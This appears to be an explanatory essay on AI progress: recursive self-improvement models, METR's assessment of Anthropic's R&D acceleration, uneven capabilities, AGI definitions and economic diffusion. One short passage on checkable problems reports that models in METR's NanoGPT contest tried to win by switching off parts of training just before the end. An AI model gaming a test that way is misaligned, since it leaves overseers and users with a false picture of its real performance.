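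Ord's own forecast is similarly lopsided, with a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80 per cent interval that runs from about three years to more than a century. He thinks that if scaling has not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, better algorithms alone may not be enough to reach AGI. Researchers might then have to wait a long time for a new approach, or return to an old one. Today's models, for example, are built on neural networks, an approach most funders had given up on by the first AI winter.

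## Is AI speeding up its own development?

The wait for a new approach would be shorter if AI systems could search for one themselves. They already write code and run experiments for the companies that build them. If that help leads to better models, and those models help more, each improvement contributes to the next. In the extreme case, known as recursive self-improvement, AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same with little or no human work. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion". But new ideas may become harder to find as earlier ones are used up.

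### When the loop gets faster

A simple model shows what the outcome depends on. Suppose AI does all the research and the company's stock of chips stays fixed. Let A be the efficiency of its software, meaning the amount of useful AI work it gets from each chip, and let E be all the research effort so far. Assume that

A = E^r

where r measures how well research pays off. To double A, the AI researchers must raise E by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But each doubling also lets the same chips do twice as much research. The time for one doubling, divided by the time for the previous one, is therefore

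2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

| Value of r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 years |
| 1 | the same length | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 25 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. If r is 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within about nine years. That is impossible, so something the model leaves out would have to slow the process before then. If r is 0.8, the software keeps improving but each doubling takes longer than the last, so replacing every human researcher would not be enough to cause an explosion.

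Outsiders can't estimate r well because they don't know how much effort went into past gains. Suppose efficiency triples in a year, roughly the rate that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found for language models. If the total research effort so far grew 2.5-fold in the same year, r is log 3 / log 2.5, or 1.2. If it grew fourfold, r is 0.8. Companies rarely publish enough about their staff and experiments to tell these cases apart. r could also fall as the easy ideas run out.

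Experiments are a further difficulty because researchers need chips to test new ideas. With a fixed stock of chips, a thousand times as many AI researchers would compete for the same machines. More efficient software means small experiments need less computing power, but this helps much less if the value of some ideas only becomes clear in a model as large as the latest ones.

### Why twelvefold help may not even double the pace

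People still do much of the research, and work that AI doesn't speed up limits the gain. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out for machines with many processors, gives the size of this effect. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a ten-week project consists of five weeks of programming and five weeks of planning and waiting for training runs, using AI to make the programming 12 times faster cuts that part to about three days. The whole project then takes 5.4 weeks, which is about 1.85 times as fast. Even instant programming would only double the project's speed, because the other five weeks would remain.

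The last tasks that AI learns to do can therefore matter more than the first. If AI sped up 90 per cent of the work 12-fold, the work as a whole would go 5.7 times as fast. If it sped up 99 per cent, the work would go almost 11 times as fast.

The law assumes that people do the same mix of work as before, but they may change it. One Anthropic researcher told METR that staff left some experiments undone when testing an idea took a day or two of programming, but that they try far more with AI's help (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The extra experiments are useful, though probably less so on average than the ones people already thought worth a day or two of work.

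### Inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from a single company. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's data and staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included around 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but, according to Brinsa, neither asked for nor received access to those models.

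METR's main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the technical summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few tests link the internal scores to the public ones, so the two indexes are not directly comparable. To look for a speed-up, analysts fit one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to those after it, then divide the second slope by the first. Using October 2025 as the dividing date, METR got a ratio of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That ratio would mean Anthropic progressed about twice as fast after that date as before it.

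The date chosen to split the data can greatly affect such a result. In April 2026 Anthropic fitted two lines to its models' scores up to Claude Mythos Preview. The second line was 1.9 times as steep as the first when the scores were split at Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as steep when they were split one model later, at Opus 4.6. Anthropic's next public model, Opus 4.7, scored close to the old trend, which suggested that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump.

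METR had newer evidence from three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Brinsa reports that these models made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump. They are also why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The released models alone gave much less reason to think that progress had sped up.

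The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow, because it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of test questions varies, it got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the assumptions it tried fitted the data about equally well. A ratio of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR's overall judgement that the pace has roughly doubled also draws on interviews and on evidence it could not publish, and not everyone on the team agreed with it.

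METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October 2026. If the pace has doubled, that means AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast if the causes multiply, or 1.8 times as fast if they add. Lifland and colleagues also used 1.7 to revise their forecast. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and that one of them said hiring was probably the biggest cause.

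METR also looked for limits that might soon stop the acceleration. It found no sign that algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. But its view changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in its current view.

### What outsiders cannot check

TheZvi writes that METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and that Anthropic cut most of the key evidence from the public version. METR could say that a conclusion depended on missing evidence, but not what the evidence was. Anthropic's cuts included the analysis of possible limits, so outside readers cannot judge whether METR overlooked one.

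Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat published. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and useful to rivals. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

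His reason is plausible, but it is the company's own, and METR recorded it without endorsing it. TheZvi infers that the unpublished evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration than the published evidence. He may be right, but METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. Anthropic's interests don't settle the matter either. It is about to sell shares and might like investors to hear that it is speeding up, but it is also asking the whole industry to slow down, which might make it reluctant to say so.

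Even with every page published, the estimate would apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says* (2026) reports METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to messier work. This matters for whether AI can speed up its own development, because an AI system can run an experiment with a clear result and still leave a person to decide what to try next. If AI improves twice as fast at well-specified work but no faster at messier work, the messier work will increasingly limit AI's contribution, as Amdahl's law predicts.

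### Do people work as much faster as they think?

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. Even if the staff were right about their own work, a twelvefold speed-up in about 55 per cent of the work that sets the company's pace would only double that pace overall, under Amdahl's law. The twelvefold claim and METR's estimate can therefore both be true.

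There is good reason to doubt people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who did 246 tasks on open-source software they knew well. For each task, METR chose at random whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20 per cent.

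Those programmers used much weaker tools than Anthropic has now, and METR's later trial, which found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, probably missed the people who benefited most, so the trials are poor evidence about the size of the effect in late 2026. But they do show how far people can misjudge it. The programmers in the first trial thought they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed when the true figure was 0.84, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimate by the same factor, the real gain is eightfold instead of twelvefold. Nobody knows whether the same factor applies to claims this much larger.

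Other estimates are lower. METR's *Featured Research* reports an early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, whose median self-reported gain in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, and warns that there are reasons to doubt even that. The essay *My picture of the present in AI*, published before Mythos Preview was announced, estimates that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 by the time of writing.

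When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain that spring, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* how the question had been worded and how long staff had spent answering it. METR (2026) had similar objections to a survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the survey provided little information about the level of risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions, and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

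A company's code output is easier to measure than how productive its staff feel. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged (added to the company's shared software) eight times as much code per day as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, used several standard economic models to estimate what this implies about research as a whole, assuming that a line of code was still worth as much as before. Under all of them, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree, and he says that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

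How much extra code raises research output depends on how useful each line is. Suppose output depends on code and on everything else, and code has a weight of one third. If the number of lines rises eightfold, each line is as useful as before and nothing else changes, output doubles, since 8^(1/3) = 2. But code that is quick to write may also be longer, or may serve purposes that nobody would have paid a programmer for. If each line is worth only a quarter as much as before, the amount of useful code doubles and output rises by 26 per cent, since 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26.

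### How much of the research does Claude lead?

Anthropic has also tried to measure automation directly. In September it published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share was below 1 per cent in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the same weaknesses could affect both the research and the ratings. The index also doesn't measure how important each piece of work is, and Claude may have taken over the easiest quarter first.

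TheZvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and come close to automating all of it by the end of that year. If Claude's share of the research keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach about 76 per cent in August 2027 and 100 per cent in early 2028. This assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the first ones. METR heard that AI still helped mainly as an assistant, but saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

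These measurements affect how Anthropic must treat its models, because its safety policy has a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In its August risk report, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a less definite private version, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

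METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra went further, writing that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for dramatic acceleration had already been crossed.

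The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates. A rule that depends on whether the factor is above 2 therefore leaves the decision largely to the judgement of the company applying it.

The index may also be a poor measure of how well a model can do AI research, the ability that matters most here. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that Model 2, one of the unreleased models, scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on AECI, or about a month of progress. Yet it did much better than Mythos Preview on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers. He suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal research and did not try to make it good at everything. A company could use such a specialised model to speed up its research considerably, even if the model scored barely higher than earlier ones on a general index.

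### Other explanations for the faster pace

Anthropic may have been catching up. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the first is right, part of the acceleration comes from an old measurement error.

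Suppose, for example, that Anthropic's index appeared to rise by 15 points a year before October 2025 and by 28.5 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If the true earlier rate was 20 points, the ratio is only about 1.4, even though the recent gains are the same. A company that starts behind can also grow faster for a while by adopting methods its rivals have already found, but that source of progress ends once it catches up.

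In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in spring 2026, Todd observed that the leading AI companies' revenue seemed to be accelerating because of Anthropic, whose growth might slow now that it had caught up with OpenAI. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. He also noted that the price of compute might be rising, as expected if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips. Ordinary customer demand could also raise the price.

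Greater spending is another possible cause of the acceleration. Training compute did not grow faster than before, but a company could also raise the pace without help from AI by hiring more researchers, buying better training data or running more experiments. METR saw figures for some of these, including headcount, and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. But its 80 per cent figure is a subjective estimate, and readers cannot repeat the calculation.

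Money can also create a slower loop, in which better models bring in more revenue to pay for the staff and chips needed to develop the next ones. This would happen even if AI wrote no research code. The loop depends on growing sales and on the supply of power and chips, so it is more exposed to a financial downturn than a software-only loop.

### Can the loop keep itself going?

If AI doubles the pace of progress, that pace may later fall back instead of rising further. In the model at the start of this section, progress in software depends on the percentage growth of all research effort so far. Suppose that this total had been growing 2.5-fold a year because companies kept adding people and machines, and that AI then doubles the speed of research but does not improve further. The pace of software progress doubles at once, but it is only 25 per cent above the old pace after one year and 9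 per cent above it after two. Research is still going twice as fast as it would without AI, but the total is also larger than it would have been, so the same work adds a smaller percentage to it.

To keep progress at twice the old pace in this example, the total would have to grow 6.25-fold a year, which is 2.5 squared. If people and machines grow only as before, AI's speed-up of research must rise from 2 to 5 after one year and to 12.5 after two. A higher r would not change these figures, because they depend only on how fast the total has to grow.

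METR's report supports the claim that AI is speeding up research more than it was a year ago. It provides much less evidence about whether AI's contribution can grow by 2.5 times every year. The absence of visible limits over the next 12 months is some reason to expect this, but the acceleration METR measured covers only about a year, and other causes contributed heavily near the start.

Under Amdahl's law, AI would have to make about 87 per cent of the research work 12 times faster to produce a fivefold speed-up overall. A 12.5-fold speed-up would require AI to do the work faster than Anthropic's staff now claim it does, because making every task 12 times faster would speed up the research only 12-fold.

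## Why does AI solve some hard problems and fail at easier ones?

AI can't yet speed up every part of its own research, because it isn't good at every part. Its capability is uneven, meaning that it does well on some tasks and fails at others that people find no harder. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The same month, OpenAI reported that its agents succeeded in only a quarter of their attempts to write one kind of software that the company relies on.

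The pattern is older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He argued that sight and movement feel effortless to us because evolution refined them over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard because we are not very good at it. A task that is hard for people therefore need not be hard for a machine, an idea now known as Moravec's paradox. But this doesn't explain why AI should be better at proofs than at routine software, since evolution prepared us for neither.

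Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* traces the word "jagged" to a 2023 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On 18 tasks, such as thinking up a new shoe for a neglected market, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12 per cent more of the work, were 25 per cent faster and gave answers that graders rated over 40 per cent better. The researchers chose another task to be just beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants had to advise a company, and the right advice depended on details in interview notes that changed the meaning of a spreadsheet. On this task, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it. Yet it seemed about as hard as the tasks GPT-4 could do. GPT-4 is long out of date, but users still have difficulty judging from how hard a task seems whether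 AI can do it.

### The mathematics, and how far anyone has checked it

Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced the Riemann proof on 20 November after about six weeks of work with Claude, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. He released it as roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a proof-checking language, with a four-page note instead of a paper. As with OpenAI's fluid-flow proof, experts still had to confirm that the code stated the right problem. They also had to rule out hidden assumptions, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

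Within a day, the Lean FRO, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its main library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof, IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its* (2026) reports. They certified the classical hypothesis, not the broader version that Alpöge also claims. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, TheZvi writes. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human fully understands it yet. The Clay institute has not decided whether its prize rules, which predate AI, allow an award.

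OpenAI's earlier proof about the equations of fluid flow is slightly less well established. Mathematicians say it appears correct but have not fully vetted it, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. It reportedly cost $15 million.

A person helped with the Riemann proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. Alpöge says Claude often "outpaced" him. Even with his guidance, few people alive could have done Claude's share of the work.

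Toner's example of AI failing at an easier task is a small shop that Anthropic let Claude run for its staff. Claude sometimes made up a payment address, so customers' money never arrived. After staff asked for tungsten cubes, it began selling metal objects without checking what they cost, and lost money on them. It also told one customer it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blazer and a red tie. This was in 2025, with a much weaker model, so office work in late 2026 is a fairer comparison.

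### Ordinary work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates vary greatly by kind of work. The table adds two figures from the same report, as cited in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

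| Task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% |

In broader categories, the agents succeeded at 69 per cent of communication tasks, 58 per cent of analysis tasks and 43 per cent of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

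Agents' measured success depends on how success is defined. In September, OpenAI's earlier report under the same title, *Research acceleration* (2026), used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and excluded unclear outcomes. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks counted as successful had needed a person to step in at least once. OpenAI also warns that part of the later improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

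OpenAI's researchers complain that the agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that needs close review. Yet 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. The median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of the team's staff to keep their agents for three months. An agent that fails at most long tasks can still be that valuable, because people learn which jobs to give it and can discard the failures.

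### Sixteen minutes or nine hours?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam converts the companies' figures into time horizons, the measure METR uses for its benchmark. He finds that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which published similar data with its Gemini Argon model. Naam raised the OpenAI figure above what the company's own data imply, to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools. Even after this adjustment, horizons estimated from benchmark scores are far longer, at roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times as long).

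We can roughly explain why the number is so small by fitting METR's S-shaped curve to OpenAI's two success rates, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric midpoint of each range).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Fitted 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Fitted 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

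The exact match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck. He used more data and adjusted it, and the 80 per cent horizons are far shorter than the tasks used for the fit. The 50 per cent horizon doubles about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80 per cent horizon barely changes. Agents at OpenAI seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

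Some of the gap between benchmark and office results comes from who is timed, since a specialist may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. If OpenAI's estimates reflect specialists working on their own code, a five-hour task on METR's scale could be a half-hour task on OpenAI's. Dividing METR's times by ten would leave gaps of about threefold and fourfold. METR's timings also contain errors. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changes by less than 10 per cent in all his analyses.

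Forecasters can reply that a constant gap, like a constant error in METR's timings, only postpones their dates. At four months per doubling, a factor of 33 would delay them by about 20 months. Naam grants that *AI 2027* had warned of such a gap. Zvi reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, after METR's findings at Anthropic, expects very rapid progress very soon.

Naam answers that the gap widened between June and October. This is his strongest point, but also the one most vulnerable to changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If researchers give agents harder short tasks as the agents improve, the measured success rate can stay flat. His figures are good evidence that AI cannot yet do most research work unsupervised, but weaker evidence about how long that will last.

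### Why checkable problems come first

Reinforcement learning needs an easy way to check answers, which mathematics has but Ord's café lacked. Newsroom America also lists choosing a new research direction as a hard case, because success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm.

Checking helps again when the finished model is at work. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a chance of only one in 1,000. With 3,000 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

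1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95%

and Lean will pick it out. An agent advising a company might also produce one excellent plan in 1,000, but without a checker nobody would know which it was. Marcus makes a related point about Claude Mythos Preview, attributing much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and verifiers rather than to larger models.

Automatic checks also encourage reward hacking. The Decoder reports that in METR's NanoGPT contest, models tried to win by switching off parts of the training just before the end. The contest's maintainer judged about 70 per cent of the models' ideas usable but called most of them mere parameter tweaking.

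AI can also fail at easier tasks because it lacks context. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one sentence, and nothing outside that sentence changes the right answer. But a request at work leaves out most of what a colleague already knows. An agent asked to "restart the training run" isn't told which of last night's changes caused the crash, who else needs the machines, or that the team stopped using the default settings in March. Agents may do well at monitoring runs and answering technical questions because much of what they need is in logs and documents. OpenAI says attendance fell at the office hours several teams held to help researchers with such questions, and one team has stopped holding them.

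Errors can also build up over a long task, as in LeCun's argument about tokens. The table shows the chance that every step succeeds if the agent doesn't correct any mistakes.

| Steps | 95% reliable | 99% reliable | 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

A small gain in reliability on single steps, from 95 to 99 per cent, more than doubles the success rate on a 20-step job. An agent that is 95 per cent reliable can get the same benefit by catching and repairing four out of five of its errors. Mistakes are easier to catch in a Lean proof, where the software reports a faulty step at once, than in a shop, where the shopkeeper may not notice that tungsten is underpriced until the money is gone.

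Compounding errors only partly explain why agents fail more often on longer tasks. If errors simply compounded, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, so OpenAI's 46 per cent on two-to-four-hour tasks would fall to 21 per cent on tasks twice as long, but it fell only to 35 per cent. The kind of work probably matters too, because some kinds suit the agents at almost any length and others hardly suit them at all.

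*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a July 2026 review, lists reliability on long tasks, genuine novelty, efficient learning and calibration (knowing how likely one is to be right) among the remaining human advantages. Poor calibration creates extra work in an office. TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of time to correct. If an agent is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, somebody has to check everything it does.

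### One model, two scores

Sometimes the weakness lies outside the model. ARC-AGI-3, the newest test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an AI agent in an unfamiliar, game-like world without instructions or a stated goal, so it has to work out everything by trial and error. People can solve all of these worlds. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 per cent, and its successor, Opus 5, reached 30.2 per cent in July.

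In September the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that passes information to a model, carries out its actions and keeps track of what has happened. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with Provider Adapter, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models, while Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features for managing context, the material a model has in view at each step. In a long game, an agent may lose a rule it discovered earlier if the harness drops it from view, which probably explains some of the difference.

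The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the figure to compare with other models, but the higher score still shows what the model can do with suitable support. Logan Kilpatrick, who runs Google's AI Studio, expects models to absorb most of this software within about 12 months, according to Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*. If he is right, the gap between the two kinds of score should shrink. He has a commercial interest in the claim, but it will be easy to test by the end of 2027.

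AI now plays strange games almost perfectly, but its abilities are still uneven elsewhere. OpenAI's October figures come from the month after Astra's release. The blogger behind thezvi writes in *AI #197* that the later GPT-6.2 Astra has the intelligence but "took steps back on many forms of usefulness", and he still mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5. His previous issue, which reported the Riemann proof, also called AI "remarkably bad" at writing. These are one user's opinions, though he uses AI heavily.

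### Which test decides that AGI has arrived?

Henry Papadatos of the French organisation SaferAI says the term "AGI" made sense when AI systems only played chess or Go, but he thinks it means less now that systems are already fairly general. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relays his remarks from the Guardian, also quotes the risk expert Malcolm Murray, who says many people moved their forecasts later once they saw how uneven AI's performance is.

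Two well-known proposed definitions of AGI treat unevenness differently. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined levels of AGI. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most mental tasks, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and the top level outperforms everyone. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compared AI with a well-educated adult on ten equally weighted abilities, taken from a leading theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent. GPT-5 scored a little under 60 per cent overall, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

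Imagine a system that outperforms 95 per cent of skilled adults at nine of those abilities but can't remember today's work tomorrow. It could count as an expert AGI on DeepMind's ladder, which requires strong performance on most tasks rather than all, although DeepMind gives some weight to learning new skills. It would score 90 per cent on Hendrycks's profile and not yet be an AGI. It might do well on ARC-AGI-3, where each world is new, but be a poor replacement for an accountant who has known the same clients for years.

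Because AI improves unevenly, forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend on how forecasters define it. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI will match skilled people at mathematics in 2026, programming in 2027, legal work in 2029, management in 2033 and learning on the job in 2036. If one defines AGI as matching people at most of the five and the other requires all five, their dates will be 2029 and 2036, even though they expect the same progress.

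Morris has since moved towards profiles as well. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose measuring how uneven each model is, partly so that users and regulators can see where it is likely to fail. A forecaster could likewise give a separate date for each ability.

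## How long does a capable system take to change the economy?

A separate date for each ability would still leave out the time employers need to put it to use. Economists call the spread of a technology through firms and daily life diffusion. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that diffusion will take decades for AI, as it did for electricity. By "normal" they do not mean minor, since they accept that AI could matter as much as the industrial revolution. They divide the process into four stages:

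1. Invention: researchers develop better methods, such as language models that can write code.
2. Application: companies turn a model into a product, such as a coding agent, because few customers can do much with a bare model.
3. Early adoption: people try the product and learn what it is good for. Many programmers first let agents write whole programs from loose instructions, and later found more disciplined ways to work with them.
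4. Adaptation: organisations, training and laws change to make full use of the technology.

Invention can be very fast without speeding up adaptation. Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to a machine learning conference, that adaptation takes decades and had not really begun even in software. He speculated that cheap code might lead companies to have programs made for each team instead of buying one product that everybody uses. That would change who employs programmers and whether software companies are needed.

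Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons for the delay. Much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so AI has to learn it on the job, often separately in each firm. Privacy rules and commercial secrecy limit how much firms can pool what they learn. Where mistakes have serious consequences, as with self-driving cars, developers have to expand their trials slowly. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, notes that the development of Waymo's cars goes back 20 years, while the chess program AlphaZero trained for three hours by playing against itself.

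Narayanan allows one exception, a break with the past such as recursive self-improvement. But he doubts even this would quickly put people out of work. New medicines, for example, would still need clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. He also thinks today's models are good enough to transform the economy over a couple of decades, even if they never improve. His disagreement with people who expect an early transformation is therefore about when and how it will come. He expects knowledge workers to become like crane operators, who stay in control while a machine does the heavy lifting. If he is right, AI will do most of the mental work, and the world will be AI-centred even if most people keep their jobs.

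### What factories had to change

The main historical evidence comes from the economic historian Paul David, who studied why electricity at first did little to raise factory productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. They did not pass half until about 1920, after which factory productivity surged.

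A steam-powered factory had one big engine, which turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. The machines that needed the most power had to stand near the engine, and the shafts kept turning even if only one machine was in use. At first many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The large gains came when every machine had its own motor. Engineers could then place machines in the order the work passed through them, usually in lighter, single-storey buildings. Workers got more autonomy, so owners also had to hire and train them differently.

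Factory owners had good reason to delay switching to electricity while their steam plants still worked. Suppose an existing steam plant costs $100 per unit of output to run, while a new electric one costs $80 to run and $30 to build. The owner keeps the steam plant, since $100 is less than $110. When it wears out, a new steam plant would cost $130 per unit, so the owner switches to electricity. If plants last 30 years and their ages are evenly spread, half of all factories still use steam after 15 years, even when every owner chooses the cheaper option.

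### Where software differs

Offices adopting AI don't have to tear out drive shafts, as factories did when they switched to electric motors. A firm can start using a new model on the day of its release, every copy works as well as the first, and the AI companies pay for the data centres. This removes most of the delay caused by durable old equipment, although a bank's thirty-year-old software can be almost as hard to replace as a building. Unlike electric motors, AI can also help with its own installation. An agent can write the code that connects it to an old database, or read years of emails to find out how a firm actually handles complaints.

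Narayanan and Kapoor reply that adoption means use, not availability, and that people need time to change their habits and learn to avoid the risks. They don't think adoption is necessarily getting faster. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) argues that adoption has sped up with each wave of computing, from the personal computer to AI. Both claims could be true, because people can try a chatbot within days while their employer takes years to reorganise.

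AI would shorten some parts of that reorganisation more than others. Suppose a firm needs 24 months to connect its systems and rewrite its procedures, and another 24 to decide who is responsible for mistakes and to satisfy regulators and customers. If AI makes only the first part four times as fast, the total falls from 48 months to 30.

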